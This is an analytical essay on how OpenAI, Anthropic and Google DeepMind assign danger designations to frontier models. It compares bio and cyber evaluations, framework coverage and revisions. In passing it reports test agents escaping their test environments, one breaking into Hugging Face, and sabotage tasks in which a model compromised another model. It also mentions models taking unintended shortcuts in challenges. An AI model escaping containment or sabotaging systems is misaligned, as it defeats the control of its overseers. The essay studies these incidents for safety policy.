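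Seven biosecurity experts also spent three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They saw substantial potential for uplift, mainly for graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. Beginners would still need practical skills, and the model made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars.

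OpenAI based its decision on the trend. Its previous models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and it reasoned that several small improvements could carry a model over the threshold even if none looked important alone. This is a sensible way to avoid crossing the threshold unnoticed, but it means the designation marks when OpenAI decided to stop waiting. The tests show no jump in ability at that point.

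The next case makes this clearer. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in August 2025, but had not done so with o3, an earlier model. SecureBio tested both, and OpenAI published the average scores:

| SecureBio test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 42.0% | 41.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 58.3% | 53.7% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 49.2% | 48.0% |
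| World-Class Biology | 44.1% | 47.6% |

SecureBio concluded that o3 and GPT-5 performed similarly. On OpenAI's own tests, o3 remained the best model on tacit knowledge, and GPT-5 led by one percentage point on a new set of troubleshooting questions. A chart of designations would still show a step up in biology from o3 to GPT-5, but most of that step probably reflects a change in how OpenAI handled uncertainty.

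### Refusals and worn-out tests

A year later, OpenAI was still resolving doubt about biology in the same direction, and its card for Astra details how. Four tests bear on the High threshold. Models often refuse questions about dangerous biology, which lowers their scores, so OpenAI also reports a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
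|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes two of the four indicative thresholds on its raw scores and three with the adjustment. The adjusted figure is meant as an upper bound, since a model would surely get some of the refused questions wrong. OpenAI also suspects that two of the three tests Astra passed are saturated, meaning they are now too easy to show differences between strong models. It decided to treat Astra as High as a precaution, and added that laboratory studies might eventually change that conclusion.

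Astra passed none of the four new tests for Critical capability in biology, and OpenAI decided that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. The indicative thresholds for these tests are tentative. OpenAI wrote that choosing a threshold was difficult for three of them, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. In one test, a model has to predict how mutations affect a human protein. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.60, and Astra scored 0.40. If the experts had favored a threshold of 0.35, the same score would have counted as a warning.

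### Google DeepMind's alerts

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a Google DeepMind model from 2025, reached the alert threshold for help with CBRN weapons. At first the company could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical Capability Level, but after further analysis it concluded that the model had not. A precautionary finding can therefore prove wrong, and a data series that included the first statement would need to be corrected.

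Gemini 3 Pro, which Google DeepMind reported on in November 2025, set off an alert in cybersecurity. It solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in the company's main set, up from 6 for Gemini 2.5 models. Each challenge tests one skill, such as writing an attack on a known flaw, and counts as solved if the model succeeds once in 10 to 200 attempts. The model found an unintended shortcut on two of the 11, but the company counted them because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly.

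The company then looked at early results from 13 harder challenges, each simulating a complete attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro could not solve any of them from start to finish. The company therefore concluded that the model had met the alert threshold but had not reached the CCL. A developer that has only saturated tests cannot rule out a higher capability level in this way.

Gemini 3 Pro did not even reach the alert threshold in the CBRN domain, although it did notably better than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on one set of laboratory questions and about the same on virology. Between the two models, the company had revised its framework, describing the new version as better calibrated to real-world harm. Its specialists also considered open-ended questions, attempts by experts to extract dangerous help, and early results from a laboratory trial using an older Gemini model. They found that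 Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved time and rarely gave enough detail for someone to act on. Outside testers reported that in chemistry and biology it might save time for people with technical training, but that it helped people with less training little and sometimes hindered them.

This is close to what OpenAI's seven experts had found in ChatGPT agent. In both cases, trained people benefited most, and errors or gaps held beginners back. OpenAI treated its model as High, while Google DeepMind found that its own had not reached the CCL. The two groups of testers used different methods, so Gemini 3 Pro may have been less helpful than ChatGPT agent, but different evidence rules alone could also explain the two decisions.

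Google DeepMind also kept protections in place for Gemini 3 Pro in both domains as a precaution, while stating that the model had not reached either CCL. Anthropic announced ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, but Google DeepMind made no designation, so an index would count only Anthropic's precaution.

### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

Astra is the clearest case of a developer changing its wording as the evidence grew. The route to Critical in cybersecurity that OpenAI emphasized requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On August 7, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out this capability in Astra. It cited internal tests from the previous few days and the views of experts, but gave no scores.

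The weaker wording was enough for OpenAI to pause internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and to begin monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. A White House official said that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release. Barak wrote that he was proud the company was "erring on the side of caution" (quoted in Constantin, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, 2026).

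The timing may have encouraged that caution. Constantin noted that in the preceding three weeks OpenAI's test agents had escaped their test environments at least three times, once breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI later said that it had paused some of its training for two weeks in response to that incident, so the pause is not evidence of Astra's abilities.

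On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said only that Astra "may" meet the threshold, based on preliminary evidence. On September 1, OpenAI announced that it had gathered more evidence and now believed Astra did meet it.

Part of that evidence came from automated tests. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which asks a model to build attacks on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. According to the OpenAI card, that score may be inflated because Astra could have learned about the flaws during training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. On this set, Astra took control of the target far more often than GPT-5.6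 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

The more direct evidence came from experiments on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the official release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. In a separate experiment, Astra turned an ordinary user's access to a hardened operating system into full control in 12 hours or less.

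These experiments showed the model doing what the threshold describes on at least two targets. But the threshold refers to "many" systems, and outside testing was less decisive. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive cyber capabilities, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group. Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet, which OpenAI's experts had allowed, and may have defined "fully hardened" more strictly. OpenAI's finding is reasonable, but it still required a judgment that striking successes on a few systems were enough to show the model could succeed on many.

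The two announcements were 25 days apart. OpenAI continued some training and testing in that time, but it attributed the new wording to additional evidence and did not claim that Astra had improved. The system card also reports findings of three different strengths for Astra. The model "meets" Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI treats it as High in biology as a precaution, and it does not reach High in AI self-improvement.

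### Six months apart with equal models

A simple calculation shows how much an evidence rule can change the date of a designation. Suppose two developers share a threshold of 100 points on a scale of dangerous capability. Their models are equally capable at all times and improve by 10 points a year. Both developers test constantly, and their measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 points, so about two-thirds of results fall within 2 points of the true value. Developer A makes a designation once there is a 10 percent probability that its model has crossed the threshold, while Developer B waits until the probability is 90 percent.

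If the errors follow a normal distribution and the developers have nothing else to go on, a model with a measured score of *m* is over a threshold *c* with probability

*P* = Φ((*m* − *c*) / *σ*)

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the error and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ equals 0.1 at −1.28 and 0.9 at +1.28. On average, then, A acts when its model is at 100 − 1.28 × 2, or about 97.4 points, and B acts at about 102.6. The two trigger points are 2.56 standard deviations apart, and the time between them is

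2.56 × 2 ÷ 10 ≈ 0.51 years

or about six months. A reader who took the two dates as measurements would conclude that A was half a year ahead, although neither model ever led. The opposite mistake is just as easy. If A and B made their announcements on the same day, they would appear to be level, but B's model would be about 5 points better.

Test quality also affects when developers make designations. If the error doubles to 4 points, A acts three months earlier than before and B three months later, which widens the gap to a year even though neither model has changed. Under a cautious rule, worse tests bring designations forward, so a developer could seem to progress faster if it neglected its tests and more slowly if it improved them.

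Real models arrive in separate releases, so a gap like this might span two releases or fall between them and disappear. The figures are invented, and real ones aren't available because none of the three companies has published the probability at which it acts. OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent resembles A's rule, and its September statement about Astra is closer to B's.

### The case for precaution, and its price

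Developer A's rule is usually the better one for safety. Let *C* be the cost of putting safeguards on a model that does not need them, and *L* the expected loss from leaving them off a model that does. If the probability that the model is over the line is *p*, designating it is the cheaper choice when

(1 − *p*) × *C* < *p* × *L*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If missing a threshold does nine times as much harm as a needless designation, the developer should designate the model once the probability that it has crossed the threshold reaches 10 percent. Waiting for 90 percent makes sense only if the needless designation does nine times as much harm, which is hard to believe when a missed threshold could mean thousands of deaths. Barak made the same point about ChatGPT agent, saying that OpenAI could not be sure the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but that releasing it without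 comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, presents OpenAI's decision as an example for other developers.

Safeguards are a burden even when a model does not need them. OpenAI estimated that its internal monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, and warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. This burden falls over time because a developer can reuse many of the safeguards it has already built. As *C* falls, a designation becomes worth making at a lower probability. A developer may therefore designate more and more models even if their abilities do not change, which could partly explain why GPT-5 received a label that o3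 had not.

Designating models on weak evidence makes designations less useful as measurements of capability. Suppose a developer designates a model once it sees a 10 percent chance that the model has crossed the capability threshold. If it judges probabilities well, about nine in ten of the models it designates at that probability are below the threshold. Its decisions not to designate are more informative, since each means that it put the chance below 10 percent. Under a 90 percent rule, a designation is strong evidence that a model has crossed the threshold, but an undesignated model could still have up to an 89 percent chance of having crossed it.

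## Which risks each developer covers, and what that does to cyber designations

A model can be plainly dangerous and well tested yet receive no designation if its developer has no threshold for the risk. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a long simulated attack on a company's computer network. It received no cyber designation because Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did slightly worse on the same test but carried a High designation in cybersecurity.

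### Six domains, three policies

The table covers version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the second version of OpenAI's and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's, the same versions compared earlier on weapons. "Threshold" means the developer has set a level and tied a response to it. "Assessed only" means the developer studies or tests for the risk but has set no such level, and "absent" means the policy includes neither a threshold nor an assessment.

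| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Threshold (two) | Threshold (High and Critical) | Threshold (one CCL), plus a tracked level |
| Radiological and nuclear | Absent | Assessed only | Covered by the same CCL and tracked level |
| Cyber | Assessed only | Threshold (High and Critical) | Threshold (one CCL) |
| AI research | Threshold (one) | Threshold (High and Critical) | Threshold (two CCLs) |
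| Manipulation | Absent | Absent | Threshold (one exploratory CCL) |
| Misalignment or sabotage | Threshold (one), met mainly with reporting | Assessed only | Tracked level only |

Google DeepMind puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under one CCL, so the level's name alone does not show whether the concern is a virus or a nuclear device. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists nuclear and radiological risks as a "Research Category", an area that could lead to severe harm but does not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. Other Research Categories cover misbehavior by the model itself, such as undermining safeguards or sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). OpenAI is developing threat models and tests for all of these, but none has a High or Critical level.

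OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework, partly by restricting political campaigning with its tools and by investigating influence operations. Google DeepMind has a CCL for models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. It calls this CCL exploratory and warns that the level may change substantially.

Anthropic's threshold for misalignment depends on how its AI systems are used as well as on what they can do. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are capable enough of subterfuge to make serious sabotage plausible. A model could therefore cross the threshold without becoming more capable, because Anthropic gave it more access. Google DeepMind's tracked level for misalignment depends on whether a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight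 well enough that the company can't rule out a significant loss of human control.

The companies' legal documents cover more risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its regulatory obligations, includes harmful manipulation, loss of control and all four kinds of weapon. Anthropic likewise addresses statutory definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance frameworks. The table would have more filled cells if it were built from these documents. But High and Critical are levels in the Preparedness Framework, so covering manipulation in a legal document does not give OpenAI a High level in manipulation to announce.

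### Missing is not zero

If a model had every dangerous ability in the table and worked under the conditions that each policy describes, Anthropic could announce that the model had crossed four thresholds, OpenAI could announce six levels (two in each of its three domains), and Google DeepMind could announce seven (five CCLs and two tracked levels). An index that counted everything would give the same model four, six or seven points, depending on who had built it.

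If a developer has no threshold in a domain, its count of designations there stays at zero, whatever its models can do. Treating that zero as a measure of capability is the same mistake as entering zeros for chemistry when comparing pupils at a school that doesn't teach it with pupils at another school.

OpenAI has a similar gap because it has no level for sabotage. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, gave GPT-5.3-Codex tasks in which it had to compromise another model. Counting the best of ten attempts at each task, the model averaged 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. It also outperformed human machine-learning practitioners. The tasks were short, and Apollo had told the model to carry out the sabotage, so the result does not show that it could hide such an act from a watchful company. But even a much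 stronger result would not have produced a designation.

### What counts as dangerous hacking

A model reaches OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyber operations. OpenAI says a model could do this by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

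The Critical threshold is higher, and a model can meet it in either of two ways. The first is to do the kind of unaided hacking that OpenAI reported in Astra, but on unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

Google DeepMind has a single cyber CCL, which a model reaches when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. None of its tracked levels covers cyber, so the nearest marker below the CCL is the alert threshold that Gemini 3 Pro reached.

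Anterola and colleagues judge that High and the CCL describe roughly the same harm, and that companies could agree on a common definition at this level. They also point out that OpenAI considers a model's capabilities while Google DeepMind considers the consequences, so a model could reach High without reaching the CCL.

A calculation with invented figures shows how the two approaches can rank models differently. A cyberattack's chance of success, like a biological attack's, is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts a year and every successful attack does the same damage. Model A automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws, which triples the chance of breaking in, but it does not help with later stages. Model B automates nothing but makes human attackers 1.5 times as likely to succeed at each stage.

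| | Breaking in | Spreading through the network | Doing damage | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30% | 10% | 10% | 30 |
| Model A | 90% | 10% | 10% | 90 |
| Model B | 45% | 15% | 15% | 101 |

Model A fits OpenAI's description of High almost word for word, if the flaws it finds are important. Model B fits less well because it leaves people in charge of every stage, although OpenAI might decide that it removes a bottleneck in some other way. B is more dangerous by Google DeepMind's measure. An index that treated High and the CCL as the same event could give A a point only at OpenAI and B a point only at Google DeepMind.

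Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI's upper level, Critical, has no equivalent at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. OpenAI's cyber designation rose from High to Critical with Astra. A Google DeepMind model already at the CCL could make the same gain in ability without receiving a new designation, because the company has no higher cyber level.

### Anthropic's deferred threshold

Anthropic once planned for a cyber threshold. Version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, described the ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks. Its examples were finding new chains of exploits, writing complex malware and running large network intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic wrote that such abilities could pose serious risks, but that the exact threshold and its safeguards were "not clear at present".

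Anthropic removed the category in version 3.0, in February 2026, without settling either question. Anterola and colleagues note that the company still evaluates its models' cyber abilities, but that its policy no longer commits it to act on the results. The four later updates, through version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, revised the thresholds for AI research and novel weapons and the rules for reporting and outside review, but none restored the cyber category.

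In that version, Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most. Most cyberattacks would fall far short of its definition of "catastrophic", which may be part of why the policy omits them. Despite this omission, Anthropic's behavior since April 2026 suggests that it regards its models as capable of harm in this domain.

### The first High designation in cyber

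OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on February 5, 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for long programming tasks. It did not have definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but made the designation as a precaution, as it had done in biology seven months earlier.

Its reasoning began with past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm. In each one, the attackers had needed three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from beginning to end, and working consistently enough to do it at scale or avoid discovery. OpenAI matched each skill with a test and set a passing mark for each:

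- In professional capture-the-flag challenges, a model breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. These test single skills along paths that the designers have laid out.
- In CVE-Bench, a model attacks real web applications without seeing their source code. OpenAI used it to measure consistency, but web applications are only a small part of what attackers care about.
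- In OpenAI's own cyber range, a model carries out a complete operation in an imitation network. The network has no active defenders and less clutter than a real one.

Because of these limits, OpenAI considered passing all three tests necessary for High but not sufficient. Earlier models had each failed at least one test, so OpenAI could place them below High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three. OpenAI could no longer rule High out, so under its precautionary approach it treated the model as High.

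GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the capture-the-flag challenges. On CVE-Bench it scored 90 percent to its predecessor's 87, a difference of about three attempts out of 102 (34 challenges, run three times each). OpenAI had ruled that GPT-5.2-Codex lacked the consistency needed for High, so this small difference may have determined whether GPT-5.3-Codex received that designation.

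The cyber range showed a larger gain, with 12 of 15 scenarios solved compared with eight. However, four of the 15 were new. On the other 11, GPT-5.3-Codex solved ten, one more than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model from November 2025. A scenario also counted as solved if the model succeeded once in 16 tries, so the results are weak evidence of how reliably it could solve them.

Irregular, which later tested Astra, ran its own challenges on GPT-5.3-Codex and two older models that OpenAI had not designated High in cyber. These were the average success rates:

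| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5.2 Thinking (not High) | GPT-5.2-Codex (not High) | GPT-5.3-Codex (High) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Evading defenses | 53% | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking matched or beat the High model in all three categories. Irregular ran the two models with different supporting software, so their scores are not strictly comparable, and the High model did better on OpenAI's own cyber range. GPT-5.3-Codex also failed every challenge in a harder Irregular set that involved planning attacks in several stages. OpenAI's decision was still reasonable, because the model had passed every available test and OpenAI therefore had no grounds for reassurance. But as with ChatGPT agent in biology, the outside results show little sign of a leap in ability when the model was designated High.

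### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives models from different companies the same cyber tests. One of them, called "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with access to the network and has to link many actions across several machines, so the test measures sustained work, unlike capture-the-flag challenges.

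AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, finished the attack in three of ten attempts. No model had finished it before. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

AISI's comparison also included GPT-5.3-Codex, which must therefore have averaged no more than 16 steps, though AISI gave it fewer full-length runs. So two Anthropic models without a cyber designation did at least as well as the first model that OpenAI treated as High.

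OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, and AISI published its results a week later. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 finished the simulation in two of ten attempts. It also beat Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results from a later round of testing, by which time AISI had received a newer checkpoint, or later version, of Mythos Preview.

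| Model | Cyber designation | Finished runs, April 2026 | Finished runs, later round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | None available | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 (newer checkpoint) |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The fair comparisons are between the two models' earlier results, three for Mythos Preview and two for GPT-5.5, and between their later results, six and three. Comparing Mythos Preview's later result with GPT-5.5's earlier one would exaggerate the gap.

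Even the fair comparisons are weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better. If the models were equally good and the five successes in April fell at random among the 20 runs, Mythos Preview would have got three or more of them half the time. On the same assumption, it would have got six or more of the nine successes in the later round about 18 percent of the time. AISI's shorter tasks did not clearly show which model was better either, since both solved nearly all of the longest ones. The newer Mythos Preview did finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

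The argument about designations requires only that the two models were roughly equal, not that Mythos Preview was better, and all of these results support rough equality. Yet OpenAI's model was designated High, while Mythos Preview had no cyber designation because Anthropic had no cyber level to assign. A chart of cyber designations for April 2026 would therefore show OpenAI at High and Anthropic at the bottom, next to developers whose models could barely hack at all.

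Mythos Preview might not have earned a High designation from OpenAI either. AISI's simulation alone doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI's definition refers to "reasonably hardened targets" and the simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

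But OpenAI does not wait for that question to be settled before treating a model as High. Its own cyber range had no active defenders, and OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule the level out. Mythos Preview had just completed an attack that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, and AISI had seen the model find and exploit flaws without help, so it would very probably have been High under OpenAI's rule.

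The difference in coverage led to another cyber designation for OpenAI. On May 5, the company released a model in its faster Instant series. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), it was the first Instant model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. This was OpenAI's second cyber designation in 12 days. Anthropic still had none, although a newer version of Mythos Preview, with the same name, had doubled the earlier version's score.

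### Safeguards without a designation

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview anyway, giving access through Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that secure the most critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) reports that by October the company's generally available models had safeguards that blocked most cyber work, and that vetted security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access with less blocking. These tiers applied to Anthropic's customers, and it had no cyber tiers for its models.

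GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI designated High in cyber, had looser access limits than the undesignated model, which was open only to selected organizations. Any logged-in user could use GPT-5.3-Codex's advanced cyber abilities by default, subject to monitoring. Users who often did high-risk work had to verify their identity to keep full access, and OpenAI also trained the model to refuse harmful requests.

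A second case came in late November, when CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that Anthropic was holding back its newest model to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if the company's progress on safety and security did not satisfy him by January. Unlike OpenAI's pause on Astra in August, which came with a public statement about the Critical level, Anthropic's delay involved no level. Anthropic's policy allows this, since the company has stated that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

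Restrictions depend on more than a model's ability, so an index builder can't reliably fill the gap by treating a tightly restricted model as though its developer had called it High. Google DeepMind, for example, takes into account what other companies have released. If a rival's public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker protections, releasing another model with that ability adds less risk, and the company may decide that lighter safeguards are enough. Two equally capable models could then have different restrictions because one came out six months after the other.

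A developer's actions matter more for safety than the labels it gives its models, and Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview were strict. But a threshold lets outsiders know in advance what a company will do and check afterwards whether it did. Because that threshold is missing, Anthropic can lift its restrictions without breaking its policy.

### Only the shared domains

An index built only from the domains that all three developers cover would include two of the six in the table above: biological and chemical weapons, and AI research. It would leave out radiological and nuclear risks, cyber, manipulation and misalignment. Comparing the developers in pairs would add cyber for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but each comparison would then use a different set of risks, so the results could not be combined into one ranking.

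The companies' thresholds in the two remaining domains still differ in definition and evidence. An index of those domains would also leave out most of what changed in 2026. In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology and found it below High in self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported the same two findings in July, and the company repeated them for Astra in September. The index would have shown no change at OpenAI over those seven months, while its models went from a doubtful High in cyber to Critical.

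AI research designations would add very little for Anthropic either, because the company did not tie its November announcement about that threshold to any model. The index would therefore consist almost entirely of biology designations.

The other choice is to keep cyber and drop Anthropic. The index would then measure hacking ability but exclude the Anthropic model that was the first to finish AISI's simulated attack.

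## How revisions change what a label means

An index limited to one developer and one domain would avoid the mismatches between companies, but the developer's own revisions could still make earlier and later values incomparable. Statisticians call a change in a measure's definition a series break. If a country starts counting people who have given up looking for work as unemployed, its unemployment rate jumps that month even if nobody has lost a job.

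### Anthropic: what happened to ASL

Anthropic's policy originally applied the term ASL to both models and safeguards. The second version, published in October 2024, applied it only to safeguards, because Anthropic wanted to attach protections to specific capabilities instead of broad categories of model. In a chart that gives Anthropic a 2 for 2023 and a 3 for 2025, the 2 therefore refers to a class of model and the 3 to a set of protections.

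The October 2024 version also changed which abilities counted. The original policy had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and keep running without human help. Reaching it would have automatically triggered higher safety standards. Anthropic turned the threshold into a checkpoint, which prompts more evaluation and faster work on safeguards. It explained that it had set the threshold while still working out the threat, and that it no longer believed these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, called for ASL-3. A model that could copy itself but couldn't help with weapons would therefore have needed stronger safeguards under the original policy and more evaluation under the revised one.

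The same revision also changed the rule on evidence. Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. It dropped a fixed sixfold buffer because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine the right size. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months of accumulated improvements to six, after finding that three months left staff too little time to improve their methods. That reason is sensible, but the longer interval can delay a designation by up to three months even if the model is the same.

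In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two. The lower threshold covered full automation of entry-level research work, and the upper one covered a dramatic acceleration in the rate of progress. Version 3.4 has a single threshold, which requires either replacing the whole research staff or doubling the pace of progress. A model that could do all of the entry-level work and nothing harder would have crossed a threshold in 2025, but would cross none under version 3.4 unless it also doubled the pace. Anthropic writes that it may make sense to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

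In the March revision, Anthropic decided that thresholds do not fall into discrete levels. It also promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards, so each new ASL designation would give it a reason to change the scale.

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, and later that month it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. The only insiders the old standard excluded were highly sophisticated employees working under a state's control. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic argued that its lower weapons threshold is about large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests) than through theft. For AI research, it was worried mainly about sabotage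 by the AI system itself.

The argument is plausible, since few amateurs could recruit an employee able to steal a model. Still, the ASL-3 standard that Anthropic activated was less strict than the one it had described at the start of the month. The policy barred Anthropic from deploying a model that needed these safeguards until they were in place, so a change in the standard could also affect how soon the company could announce ASL-3.

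In version 3.0 of its policy, released in February 2026, Anthropic stopped defining future levels as fixed lists of controls. It found such lists "overly rigid" and now asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk, though it still uses ASL numbers for the protections on its existing models. In March 2025, it had added an upper weapons threshold for models that substantially help moderately resourced state programs, and said that crossing it would require safeguards beyond ASL-3. Version 3.4 attaches no new ASL number to its protections against novel weapons. An index that scored Anthropic by ASL number could therefore stay at 3 however capable the company's models became.

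Three of the four updates since then reworded a threshold. The AI-research threshold changed in April and again in July, and the novel-weapons threshold changed in May. Anthropic called the April changes mostly clarifications, but in July it conceded that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In November, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the research threshold, which was then on its third wording since February.

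### OpenAI: from four levels to two

OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, summarizes it as a system that limits whether models can be deployed or developed based on their risk levels. The April 2025 version kept that aim but changed most of what a label means.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
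|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| Categories | Cybersecurity; CBRN weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical; AI self-improvement |
| What a rating describes | Risk, rated both before and after safeguards | Capability, with safeguards assessed separately |
| Bar for release | Medium or below after safeguards | Adequate safeguards if the model is High |

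Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could not release a model that was still rated High after safeguards. Under the second, it routinely releases High models, because the label now describes what a model could do without safeguards. Someone who remembers only the old rule might think a High release in 2026 violates it.

Removing the Low and Medium levels made little difference to OpenAI's decisions. In his commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that every OpenAI model would be at least Low, that any decent model would by then be at least Medium, and that everyone agreed Medium models were fine to release. But he argues that the lower levels helped people compare models by creating a scale from 0 for no danger to 4 for Critical. Numbering the levels this way implies measurable distances between them, although they are only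 ranked. Still, the ranking distinguished models that the current levels group together.

OpenAI dropped persuasion because it did not fit the new definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz found this unconvincing. He quotes an assessment from OpenAI's own model o3, which describes the argument as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommends bringing persuasion back, at least as a research category. The old Critical level for persuasion described content that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Mowshowitz accepts that society has to provide part of the response to such a capability, but thinks OpenAI should still track it.

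### A rating that disappeared

OpenAI lists six systems whose results it had published by April 2025: GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. Its ratings before the revision distinguished Low from Medium. In August 2024 it rated GPT-4o Medium in persuasion and Low in the other three categories. In February 2025 it rated deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, Medium in all four. OpenAI replaced the framework on April 15, 2025. The next day it released o3, the first model under the new rules, which it found to be below High in every category.

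Suppose an index scores Low as 0, Medium as 1, High as 2 and Critical as 3, adds up the scores across categories, and gives 0 to a model with no level.

| System | Score under the 2023 version | Score under the 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 |
| Deep research | 4 | 0 |
| o3 | Never rated | 0 |

The second column assumes that OpenAI would have put deep research below High, as it did o3. It has no place for GPT-4o's Medium rating in persuasion, because OpenAI has since dropped both the category and the level. The model itself is as persuasive as it was when OpenAI tested it in 2024. The fourfold difference between GPT-4o and deep research also disappears in this column.

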